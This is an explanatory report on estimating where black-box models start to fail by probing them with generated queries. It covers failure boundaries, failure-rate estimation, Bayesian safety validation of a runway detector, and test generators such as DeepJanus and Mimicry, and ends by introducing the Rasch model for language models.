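# Estimating where a black-box model stops generalising by probing it with generated queries

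## What does it mean to find where a black-box model stops generalising?

A machine-learning model generalises when it gives correct answers on inputs it did not learn from. Every model does this over some range of inputs and fails outside it. A digit recogniser reads tidy handwriting but misreads a scrawl, and a language model may add short numbers correctly but long ones badly. Developers who have a model's weights and training data can use them to study that range. A company that rents a language model through an API (an interface that accepts a prompt and returns a reply) can only send inputs and read outputs. One way to work under that restriction is automatic test generation, in which a program generates many inputs, sends them to the model, and often uses the results so far to choose what to send next.

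Testers differ on what counts as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also applies the term to systems whose internals are open but too complex to reason about, which covers most large neural networks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses the narrower sense that matters here, in which a tester can interact with the system only by passing inputs and observing outputs. The tester usually cannot see the training data either, and so cannot tell whether a right answer comes from generalising or from memory. In practice, the tester therefore looks for where the model starts to fail.

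A query is one input sent to the model, together with the output it returns. A judge, which can be a program, a simulator, a person or another model, decides whether that output is correct. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) uses addition as an example. The input is a pair of numbers, the output is a string, and the judge checks whether the string equals the sum.

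Many models' outputs are partly random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. An input's pass probability is the chance that the judge accepts the model's output on any given run. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) estimates it from 40 runs per prompt, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 when the true value is one half. The failure boundary is the set of inputs at which the pass probability crosses a chosen level, usually one half, and a boundary item is a test input whose pass probability is close to that level. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, the pass probability is either 0 or 1, and the boundary is where it jumps between them.

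The operating distribution $p$ describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and the proposal distribution $q$ describes how often the tester's generator produces it. They usually differ, often on purpose, because a generator that imitates ordinary use produces mostly inputs the model handles easily.

### An invented example: adding long numbers

Suppose a tester asks a model to add pairs of random numbers, with 40 different sums at each of four lengths: 4, 8, 12 and 16 digits. All the figures are made up.

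| Digits | Passes out of 40 | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 8 | 36 | 0.90 | +2.2 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.10 | −2.2 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of passes divided by failures. From 8 digits to 16 they fall by 2.2 for every four digits, or 0.55 per digit, and they reach zero at 12. A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, so the tester can write the chance of a pass at length $n$ as

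$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.55(n-12)}}.$$

At 4 digits the curve gives 0.988, or about 39.5 passes in 40, close to the 40 observed. A maximum-likelihood fit to all four rows steepens the slope slightly, to −0.58, and leaves the crossing at 12.0 digits, with a standard error of about 0.4. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the boundary is therefore roughly 11.2 to 12.9 digits. For 24-digit sums, the same fit predicts about one pass in 1,000 attempts, with an interval from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 120.

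Those intervals cover only random variation from sampling. They assume that the curve has the right shape and that only length makes a sum hard, and neither assumption is safe. A pass share of one half at 12 digits could mean that the model has an even chance on every 12-digit sum, or that it always gets the same half right and the other half wrong, perhaps failing the ones where a carry runs through many columns. Running the same sums repeatedly would distinguish these cases. If carries matter, the boundary is a line across a plane of length and carries, and the tester needs a multidimensional surrogate (a low-compute statistical model fitted to query results) to trace it. Wang and colleagues use the same logistic form with an estimated difficulty in place of length (the Rasch model, from educational testing).

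Real boundaries can also be much steeper than this one. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in sequences of increasing length. They put each model's boundary at the length where the exact count stops being its majority answer. Accuracy typically fell from above 0.8 to below 0.2 over a range of lengths no wider than a tenth of the boundary length, whereas the same fall in the invented curve takes about 40 per cent of its boundary length. The prediction for 24 digits also lies well beyond the last measurement. If the model hands very long sums to a calculator, it would get nearly all of them right, and the tester could not have learned this from the table.

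The tester also assumed that the test sums resemble the ones people will ask. Small differences in format can matter a great deal. In Dai and Fan's study, one frontier model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. If users paste in figures with currency symbols, the boundary might be far from 12 digits.

Last, the fit depends on the judge marking answers correctly. If a checking program could not read commas inside numbers, and a model added commas more often as its answers got longer, the program would reject more correct sums as length increased. The fitted curve would look smooth and convincing, but it would reflect the program's defect rather than the model's ability.

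### Failure boundaries and decision boundaries

Researchers who test image classifiers also search for boundaries, but these are often decision boundaries, which separate inputs that the classifier labels differently. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) look for images on which the classifier is equally, or almost equally, confident in two or more classes. Their tool starts from an image of one class and blends in features of the class the model ranks second, until the two confidences are about equal. A decision boundary is defined without reference to the true labels, so even a perfect classifier has them, for example between the images it labels as fives and those it labels as sixes.

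*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the reverse case, a classifier that labels every input "dogs". It is perfectly robust, because no small change to an image alters its label, and it has no decision boundary, but it is wrong about every cat. With two classes and a deterministic model, the failures are the inputs between the place where the model switches label and the place where the correct label switches. If the two places coincide, there is no failure boundary.

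*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) comes closer to a failure boundary. Its "frontier of behaviours" consists of pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. Riccio and Tonella also check whether these inputs are valid for the system's job, which matters for interpreting any boundary. When they tested the lane-keeping component of a simulated self-driving car, the frontier of a well-trained version consisted almost entirely of roads that break the rules of highway design. The frontier of a poorly trained version was the only one that gave reason to worry, because it included many ordinary roads.

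The terminology is not settled. Wang and colleagues use "decision boundary" for the region where a language model passes half the time. This report calls it a failure boundary because an evaluator's verdict on each response defines it.

### A failing input, a boundary, a failure rate

Testers who say they are looking for a model's limits may be after any of three results. The most modest is a single failing input; engineers call the search for one falsification. The failure boundary is more ambitious, since it marks off a whole region. The failure rate in use is the share of real inputs on which the model fails:

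$$\text{failure rate}=\int \bigl(1-\text{pass probability of }x\bigr)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: falsification, finding the most likely failure under a model of the environment, and estimating the failure rate.

A failing input is weak evidence of where the boundary lies. In Dai and Fan's counting study, the first wrong answer was an isolated error in 284 of 296 measurements, and reliable counting continued beyond it. Running a falsifier for longer may not help much, because falsifiers tend to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, and leave the others unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

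A set of failing inputs does not give a failure rate. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of software testing: debug testing, which looks for faults in order to remove them, and operational testing, which draws inputs as real use would and observes the failures. Debug testing may find more failures, but many of them may rarely occur in operation, and it yields no defensible estimate of reliability. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes the same trade-off for neural networks, where test suites tend not to be both representative of real use and good at exposing failures.

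A boundary also doesn't determine the failure rate, which depends on which inputs people send. The hand-fitted addition curve has its boundary at 12 digits. On that curve, the model fails about 2 per cent of the time if nine sums in ten have 4 digits and the rest have 8, but 70 per cent of the time if half have 12 digits and half have 16. Knowing the boundary does help identify inputs that will probably fail, but only along whatever the tester chose to vary, and it doesn't reveal isolated failures before that point.

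Conversely, knowing that the failure rate is 2 per cent does not tell a tester whether the failures are confined to long sums or scattered over sums of every length. The tester can even bound the rate without finding any failures. If 300 independent draws from the operating distribution all pass, the failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

Moss and colleagues seem to disagree. They hold that estimating the failure rate also accomplishes the other testing tasks, because it produces a distribution of failures. That is true of their procedure, which fits a surrogate over the input space and uses it to estimate the failure boundary, the most likely failure and the failure rate. The surrogate's assumption that nearby inputs behave alike connects these results, and the failure rate alone would not provide the other two.

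### What "generalisation bound" means

In learning theory a generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, gives the standard form: with high probability,

$$\text{error on new data}\le\text{training error}+O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the model and $m$ the number of training examples. When $d$ exceeds $m$, as it does for most modern networks, the bound says only that the gap cannot exceed 1, which everybody knew. Theorists have found better measures of complexity than a parameter count, at some cost. One early route to a useful bound for language models compressed them more than a hundredfold, which, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), crippled their performance. Such a bound also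 covers the compressed model and may not hold for the original, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes.

In *Requential Coding* (2026), the generalisation bound tightens as models grow from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. But calculating it requires the model's loss on its training data and the length of a compressed description of the model, and someone with only API access has neither. The bound also applies to the average error in predicting the next piece of text, which is quite different from the share of sums a model gets wrong.

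A bound from held-out tests needs no such access. The tester draws fresh examples, counts the errors and computes a confidence limit. In an example from Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005), 38 errors in 100 examples put the true error rate between 30 and 47 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. The calculation does not depend on the model's size or training. Langford's one unverifiable assumption is that the examples are independent draws from the distribution in question. Nagarajan objects that a bound of this kind explains nothing about why a model generalises. That is a fair objection from a theorist, but a tester can measure how often a product will fail without that explanation. For a black-box model, then, a generalisation bound is a statement, made with a given confidence, that the failure rate on unseen inputs from a specified distribution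 is below a specified number.

"Generalisation bound" is also used loosely to mean a limit in input space, as in "this model's generalisation bound is 12 digits". The language of testing encourages this use. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), for instance, classes the search for inputs near a decision boundary as a form of "generalization testing". The loose use makes a location sound like a guarantee. "Twelve digits" includes no distribution, confidence level or failure rate, and it suggests that everything shorter is safe, when the invented model already gets one 8-digit sum in ten wrong. "Failure boundary" is a better name for the location because it means only a place where the pass probability crosses one half.

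## How is the boundary found when a simulator or image generator makes the inputs?

A tester looking for a failure boundary needs inputs that vary in small, controlled steps. A flight simulator renders a picture for any combination of a few settings, such as distance and angle. If there are only two settings, a tester can try to map the whole boundary and calculate a failure rate from the map. An image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, has hundreds of settings, most of them unnamed. The main tools for image generators only collect examples on or near the boundary.

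### Fitting a surrogate to passes and failures

Moss and colleagues developed Bayesian safety validation for aircraft software tested in a simulator. Let $x$ be one combination of simulator settings, and let $y=1$ if the model fails there and $y=0$ if it passes. Each simulation is slow, so the procedure also uses its surrogate to choose the next query.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Moss and colleagues use

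$$k(x,x')=s_\sigma^2\,e^{-|x-x'|/\ell},$$

where $s_\sigma$ sets how widely the function varies and $\ell$ sets how far the correlation reaches. Both are about 0.9. Two inputs 0.1 units apart then have a correlation of 0.90, and two inputs 3 units apart have a correlation of 0.04. This is where the assumption that nearby inputs behave alike comes in.

A Gaussian process can take any real value, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Moss and colleagues therefore fit the process to log-odds. A certain pass or a certain failure has infinite log-odds, like the 4-digit row of the addition table, so they first move each result slightly inwards, from 0 to $\varepsilon$ or from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$. The transformed result is

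$$z=\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{\varphi(y)}{1-\varphi(y)},\qquad \varphi(y)=y(1-\varepsilon)+(1-y)\varepsilon,$$

where $s$ controls how steeply the predicted probability rises. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $s=1$, for example, a pass becomes −4.6 and a failure +4.6.

After $n$ queries, the surrogate's prediction at a new input $x$ has mean and variance

$$m(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{z},\qquad \hat\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

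Here $\mathbf{z}$ lists the $n$ transformed results, $K$ is the table of kernel values between every pair of queried inputs, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each queried input. The mean is a weighted sum of past results, with most of the weight on results near $x$. The logistic function turns it back into a predicted failure probability,

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,m(x)}},$$

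apart from a small correction that undoes the $\varepsilon$. The predicted failure boundary is the set of inputs where $\hat f(x)=0.5$.

Far from every query, $m(x)$ is close to zero and the surrogate's predicted failure probability is close to one half. The uncertainty $\hat\sigma(x)$ depends only on where the tester has queried, not on the results. A surprising failure among passes therefore changes the prediction nearby but does not increase $\hat\sigma(x)$ there.

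*Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (2025) also uses the log-odds device, applying it to the chance that a structure's response exceeds a critical level. More often, engineers fit the process to a continuous measurement of how close the system came to failing, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), so the surrogate can learn from near misses. Moss and colleagues designed their surrogate for systems that give only a pass or a failure.

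### Three rules for the next query

Each round adds three queries, each chosen by a different rule. All three rules use the operating distribution $p(x)$, which the tester has to supply.

Exploration picks the input with the largest value of

$$\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)},$$

where $t$ is the number of the round and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how fast the influence of $p$ fades. Early on, this favours inputs that are both unfamiliar and common in use. Suppose one input is a hundred times rarer than another. Its weight is a hundredth of the other's when $\alpha t=1$, but 63 per cent of it when $\alpha t=10$. In late rounds the exponent is nearly zero, and the rule simply fills the largest remaining gaps.

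Boundary refinement picks the input with the largest value of

$$\bigl[\hat f(x)\bigl(1-\hat f(x)\bigr)+\lambda\hat\sigma(x)\bigr]\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}.$$

The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ peaks at 0.25 where the surrogate's predicted failure probability is one half, and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches zero or one. Moss and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight given to uncertainty, to 0.1, so the rule mostly picks queries near the currently predicted boundary.

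Failure sampling draws an input at random from the region where

$$\hat h(x)=\hat f(x)+\lambda\hat\sigma(x)\ \ge\ 0.5,$$

with a chance proportional to $\hat h(x)\,p(x)$. The added $\lambda\hat\sigma$ makes the region deliberately pessimistic. An unexplored input has $\hat f$ near one half, so it counts as a possible failure until a pass nearby brings the prediction down. Within the region the rule prefers inputs that are common in use, because mistakes about those change the failure rate most.

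When the search ends, the procedure estimates the failure rate from the surrogate. For a model that always gives the same result on the same input, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two settings and compute

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

where $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 if $\hat f(x_i)\ge 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. This takes no further simulation. It also means that the estimate is only as good as the map, since the observed failures enter it only through the surrogate. For systems with random outputs they use the observed results directly, with importance weights that correct for the difference between $q$ and $p$.

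### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues applied the procedure to a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's front camera. They varied two settings in the flight simulator X-Plane: the glide slope (angle of descent), from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A picture counted as a failure if the network missed the runway, which was simple to judge because the simulator always put a runway in front of the aircraft.

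For the operating distribution, they assumed that glide slopes are normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the network has to detect the runway more often as the aircraft gets closer. After 333 rounds, or 999 queries, the network had failed 571 times (57.2 per cent). The estimated failure rate in use was 0.58 per cent.

The two figures differ by a factor of about 100 because they refer to different distributions. The 57.2 per cent is the share of failures among the inputs the search chose, which is high because two of the three rules steer the search towards predicted failures and their edges. The 0.58 per cent is the share of the operating distribution, which represents real approaches, that falls inside the predicted failure region.

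If the testers had instead drawn 999 approaches at random from the operating distribution, they would have expected about 6 failures. That is too few to show the shape of the failure region, whereas the search found several separate regions. But a random sample would have given a confidence interval that holds whatever the region's shape. Six failures in 999 independent draws would put the failure rate between about 0.2 and 1.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate of 0.58 per cent has no interval. Moss and colleagues show that it settled after just over 400 queries, but an estimate can settle on a wrong value if the surrogate has missed something.

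Nobody knew the detector's true failure rate, so Moss and colleagues could not check their estimate. They also stress that it depends heavily on the assumed operating distribution, which they suggest learning from flight data. It is also unclear whether the simulated runways look enough like real ones. The researchers were nonetheless using the procedure to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

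### Accuracy where the answer is known

The evidence for accuracy comes from three toy problems with two inputs each, in which a formula defines the failure region and the true failure rate is known. Moss and colleagues modelled one of them on the runway detector's failure region. In that problem, failures fill about a third of the input space but are so rare under the operating distribution that plain random sampling gave no usable estimate with 252,500 draws.

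With 999 queries, Bayesian safety validation came within 0.7 per cent of the true failure rate on this problem. Moss and colleagues then fitted the same surrogate to the same number of queries, chosen by four schemes that ignore earlier results, such as a regular grid and uniform random sampling. These estimates were off by 26 to 58 per cent, even though each surrogate classified more than 99 per cent of the input space correctly. The surrogates' mistakes were in the small part of the space that matters, where the failure region reaches the inputs most likely in use, so a tester who checks a surrogate by its overall accuracy could miss them.

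The advantage was smaller on a problem with three smooth failure regions, where the error was 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the regular grid.

To see what each rule contributes, Moss and colleagues ran every combination of them on a problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely to come up in use than the other. Each combination had 90 queries, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

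| Rules in use | Relative error in failure rate | Queries that failed | Input space classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.044 | 4% | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement | 0.937 | 41% | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling | 0.217 | 71% | 96.0% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 0.185 | 19% | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 0.248 | 44% | 96.5% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 0.101 | 32% | 97.6% |
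| All three | 0.036 | 30% | 97.8% |

Boundary refinement alone gave an estimate that was wrong by 94 per cent. Moss and colleagues explain that, without exploration, the rule keeps refining the boundary of a single failure region. It may trace the edge of one square very well without searching for the other.

The best result came from all three rules together, but exploration alone was almost as good, at 0.044 against 0.036. With five seeds, I would not read much into that difference.<br>

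The extra rules matter more for finding failures. The most likely failure found with all three rules was about eight times as likely to occur in use as the most likely one found by exploration alone.

Moss and colleagues also tested the procedure on a system with random outcomes, in which a simulated agent navigates by noisy readings of its position. In one version, the agent failed on only 0.041 per cent of ordinary runs, but about 9 per cent of the procedure's queries produced a failure. The procedure's estimate also stabilised after fewer runs than ordinary sampling needed.

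### Missed stretches of boundary

Concentrating queries near the predicted boundary can fail even when there is only one boundary. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) studied this with support vector machines, classifiers that give each input a score and place the boundary where the score is zero. Margin sampling queries the candidates whose scores are closest to zero. It resembles Moss and colleagues' boundary refinement, but without the terms for uncertainty and for how likely an input is to occur in use.

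Betti and colleagues tested several methods on three curves in a square, each wavier than the last, and averaged the results over 200 random starts. They measured error using the F1 score, which reflects how well the classifier sorts a large set of test points, and the Hausdorff distance. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on either the true or estimated boundary to the nearest point on the other, so a single missing stretch is enough to make it large.

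On the gentlest curve, every adaptive method reached a high F1 score within 100 queries. On the two wavier curves, margin sampling had a worse Hausdorff distance than random sampling because it tended to miss entire stretches of the boundary. Margin sampling queries near its current estimate of the boundary, and the results sharpen that part of the estimate, so the next batch lands in the same place. On the waviest curve, random sampling was the best method by both measures early on.

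To fix this, Betti and colleagues move along the estimated boundary as well as towards it. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats a candidate input as a ball rolling in a valley whose floor is the estimated boundary. The ball travels along the floor and seldom climbs far up the sides. They then query a widely spaced batch of the inputs it visits. This gave the lowest Hausdorff distance on the wavier curves. Ordinary margin sampling also improved a great deal when they made it choose widely spaced points.

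They also found that a Gaussian process fitted to a simulator's numerical output tends to smooth away a jump in that output at the boundary. On a four-parameter model of a genetic switch, this approach did not reach an F1 score of 0.95 in any run, while the classifiers did much better. The finding does not directly apply to the method of Moss and colleagues, which fits pass-or-fail results and needs the surrogate's prediction only to fall on the correct side of one half.

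Betti and colleagues' method still refines only pieces of the boundary that the initial queries revealed, and they see no clear reason why it would discover a separate piece. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) describes the same limitation. Its algorithm joins the queried inputs into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in more dimensions, and classes a triangle as safe if the model passes at every corner, so it can miss a small failure region inside.

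Missing part of the boundary also biases the estimated failure rate. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) shows this using a crude surrogate for the whole input space and a finer one near the predicted boundary. In one example with fairly common failures, the crude surrogate's estimate was off by 6.8 per cent. Local refinement cut the error to 1.6 per cent with 11 model evaluations in total, and the error disappeared once the refined zone covered the whole transition between passing and failing. More queries inside the zone do not correct errors in parts of the transition outside it.

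### What happens with more settings

Moss and colleagues varied only two settings in the runway study. They suggest adding others, such as roll angle, time of day and weather, but each one multiplies the number of grid points. Their two-dimensional grid has 250,000 points. A six-dimensional grid with the same spacing would have about 16 quadrillion, too many even for a fast surrogate, and they acknowledge that the grid may not scale.

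A better way of calculating the estimate would not remove the need for more queries. Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, worked out how the cost of locating a boundary grows with the number of dimensions $d$. Their algorithm divides the input space into cells and subdivides only those that may contain the boundary. They define the error $\epsilon$ as the volume of input space on the wrong side of the estimated boundary. With noise-free results and simple linear interpolation inside each cell, the costs grow as

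$$\text{adaptive: }\epsilon^{-(d-1)/2},\qquad\text{uniform grid: }\epsilon^{-d/2}.$$

An adaptive method saves runs because it has to cover only the boundary, which has $d-1$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional input space. In two dimensions, cutting the error tenfold multiplies the number of runs by about 3 for the adaptive method and by 10 for a uniform grid. In ten dimensions, the factors are about 32,000 and 100,000. Adaptive search is still about three times more efficient, but neither method is practical. If the tester has to estimate each pass probability from repeated runs, the same tenfold improvement multiplies the number of runs by a further 100.

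These rates assume that the underlying function changes at a limited speed, and Croci and colleagues prove them optimal only for methods that subdivide cells in this way. A surrogate that correctly assumes a simpler boundary could need far fewer queries. In practice, though, methods still become less practical as the number of dimensions grows. Gerasimov and Vořechovský recommend their triangulation for at most eight dimensions. Betti and colleagues tested two to six dimensions and found that margin sampling with widely spaced points had difficulty reaching high accuracy from four dimensions upwards. Their own method performed better, although they expect it to become slow in very high dimensions.

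### DeepJanus: evolving pairs across the frontier

Even a small picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 dimensions. Riccio and Tonella reduce that number by changing the digit's shape instead of its individual pixels. Their tool, DeepJanus, converts the picture into a few smooth curves, moves the points that control them, and redraws the picture. To test a self-driving car, it moves the points that define the centre line of a road.

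To find the pairs of inputs that make up the frontier of behaviours, DeepJanus begins with inputs the system gets right, copies each one, and slightly changes one of the copies. An evolutionary algorithm then repeatedly alters the pairs and keeps the best, according to two scores. The first,

$$f_1=\text{distance to the nearest archived pair}-k\times\text{distance between the two members},$$

is higher for pairs that differ from those already found and whose members are close together. The constant $k$ balances the two aims. The second score uses a measure of how well the system did on each member, positive for correct behaviour and negative for a failure:

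$$f_2=\begin{cases}e_1e_2 & \text{if } e_1e_2>0,\\-1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For digits, $e$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. For the car, $e$ is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre. The algorithm minimises $f_2$, which moves both members towards the frontier until one is on each side.

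An archive stores the pairs that have one member on each side of the frontier. If a new pair is too similar to an archived one, it replaces that pair when its members are closer together and is otherwise left out. The algorithm also replaces some of its worst pairs with new ones, preferably generated from starting inputs that have not yet led to the frontier. Riccio and Tonella added the reward for diversity because early versions got stuck on a tiny part of the frontier, much as margin sampling did for Betti and colleagues.

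The tests covered two versions of a digit classifier, with accuracies of 99.1 and 84.3 per cent, and two versions of a lane-keeping system in the driving simulator BeamNG. One lane-keeping system was trained on a varied set of roads and the other on a single winding road. A run on digits used 100 pairs and 4,000 generations, producing about 400,000 altered pairs. The runs on roads, where each test is a simulated drive, used 12 pairs and 100 generations.

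People recruited online then read the misclassified digits. They recognised the intended digit in 69 of 90 pictures (77 per cent) from the better classifier's frontier, and in 82 of 90 (91 per cent) from the weaker one's. The lower figure favours the better classifier, because more of its failures are on digits that people can't read either. Only one person judged each picture, so some misreadings may be individual mistakes. For roads, Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if it met the minimum bend radius in American highway guidelines. One of the 142 frontier roads for the better system was valid, against 56 of 229 for the weaker system.

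Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with a baseline, DLFuzz, which uses the network's gradients to alter pixels directly and so needs access to its internals. They measured how far each tool's misclassified digits were from a plain printed version of the same digit. DeepJanus's digits were farther away for the better classifier than for the weaker one, as expected if the better classifier tolerates more distortion. DLFuzz's digits showed no significant difference in distance between the two classifiers. Riccio and Tonella could not run DLFuzz on the car because it alters single pictures and cannot be used during a continuous drive.

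### Mimicry: steering an image generator

A photograph of a shark is harder to redraw as curves than a digit is, so Weißl and colleagues use StyleGAN, an image generator that represents a picture as several layers of numbers. The early layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour.

Their tool, Mimicry, generates a picture of a chosen class and checks that the classifier labels it correctly. It then generates a picture of the second-ranked class and blends the two layer by layer:

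$$w'_j=\kappa_j\,w_{0,j}+(1-\kappa_j)\,w_{g,j}.$$

Here $w_{0,j}$ and $w_{g,j}$ are the numbers in layer $j$ for the original and the target picture, and $\kappa_j$ is the share taken from the original. The search only has to choose one weight per layer, which is a much smaller problem than searching over pixels. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\frac{|\hat y_1-\hat y_2|}{\hat y_1+\hat y_2},$$

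where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the classifier's confidences in the two classes. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, and confidences of 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. A second objective rewards sets of weights that differ from earlier ones. If another class moves into second place during the search, it becomes the new target.

Weißl and colleagues tested one type of classifier, WideResNet-50-2, on five image sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ten classes of ImageNet's larger photographs. They compared Mimicry with DeepJanus on the first three sets and with Sinvad on all five. Sinvad uses an older kind of image generator and perturbs its settings with random noise. Each tool could use up to 15,000 predictions per boundary image.

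Mimicry's images came closest to equal confidence on every set, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST was not statistically significant. Its images also stayed near the intended class. On ImageNet, the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two for 7 per cent of Mimicry's images and 59 per cent of Sinvad's. On the two sets of photographs, Sinvad's stopping rule ended its searches very early, so those comparisons partly reflect that rule.

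About 20 people per set then reported which classes they could see in ten images from each tool. The table gives the share of judgements in which they recognised any of the classes, which Weißl and colleagues count as valid. The share in which they recognised the original class is in brackets.

| Images | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% (46%) | 79% (36%) | 83% (69%) |
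| FashionMNIST | 94% (42%) | 76% (27%) | 82% (27%) |
| SVHN | 87% (24%) | 67% (13%) | 79% (33%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% (47%) | 59% (26%) | not applicable |
| ImageNet | 71% (19%) | 71% (24%) | not applicable |

Mimicry has the highest validity, apart from a virtual tie on ImageNet. But Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid only if people still saw the original digit, and by that standard DeepJanus does better than Mimicry on both MNIST and SVHN. The distinction matters for finding failures because if a picture began as a 5 and people now see a 6, a classifier that answers "6" has made no mistake. A simulator avoids this problem because the contents of the scene are known. When Mimicry blends two classes, the correct answer can change along the way, and the tool cannot detect where.

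Later work mostly develops the same idea. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* blends pairs of images and uses binary search to find where the label changes along the path between them, halving the interval at each step. If the label changes only once, ten halvings locate the change to within a thousandth of the path. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, this method found more faults than one that varies the generator's settings at random, and its images were more diverse and more often valid. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes LATTE, which moves each starting image in directions set by examples from several other classes. Across five datasets and ten models, LATTE exposed more faults, and more varied ones, than earlier tools of this type, and many of its images stayed close to their starting points.

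These tools still rely on StyleGAN or similar generators, even though diffusion models can produce high-quality pictures. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) explains that diffusion models take a lot of computation to run and that their internal settings do not separate features such as pose and lighting, which makes it harder to change one at a time.

DeepJanus's digit search and Mimicry both need the classifier's confidence scores, which some APIs do not return. Mimicry also uses a generator trained on the same data as the classifier. A tester who rents a model would usually have to train the generator on other images, and would then find the boundary only among similar images. Binary search between two images needs only the classifier's labels, so it can still be used when the scores are hidden.

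## How is the boundary found in a language model?

A surrogate that assumes nearby inputs behave alike is of no use on a language model until the tester has decided what makes two prompts "nearby". The engineers who tested the runway detector could vary glide slope and distance, and a small change in either made a small change in the picture. A prompt has no such settings, and shared wording is not a reliable substitute, because deleting "not" from a question can reverse the right answer and two questions with no words in common may be equally hard.

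For some tasks the tester can count something, such as the digits in a sum or the items in a list. Most requests have nothing to count, so the tester has to construct an axis. In active learning over a space of capabilities, a language model lists the skills that make up a field, and a second model turns each description into a point, with similar descriptions close together. The tester can then fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far and use it to choose the next skill to test, much as Moss and colleagues did with simulator settings. This works only if skills with similar descriptions have similar pass rates. The tester can check this by testing some of the skipped skills and comparing their scores with the predictions.

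The tester can instead look for the boundary along a scale of difficulty, regardless of what the prompts are about. The tester measures a prompt's difficulty by how often a set of other models pass it.

### The Rasch model

Georg Rasch published the standard version of this idea in 1960, for intelligence and attainment tests. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $\beta$, and sets

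$$\text{pass probability}=\sigma(\theta-\beta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

The log-odds of a pass are $\theta-\beta$, the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. The invented addition curve is a special case in which the model's ability is 0 and a sum of $n$ digits has difficulty $0.55(n-12)$. Unlike the difficulties in that curve, Rasch difficulties are estimated from pass counts, so the tester needs no theory of what makes an item hard. A language model's failure boundary is the set of items with $\beta=\theta$, so locating it requires estimating only $\theta$.

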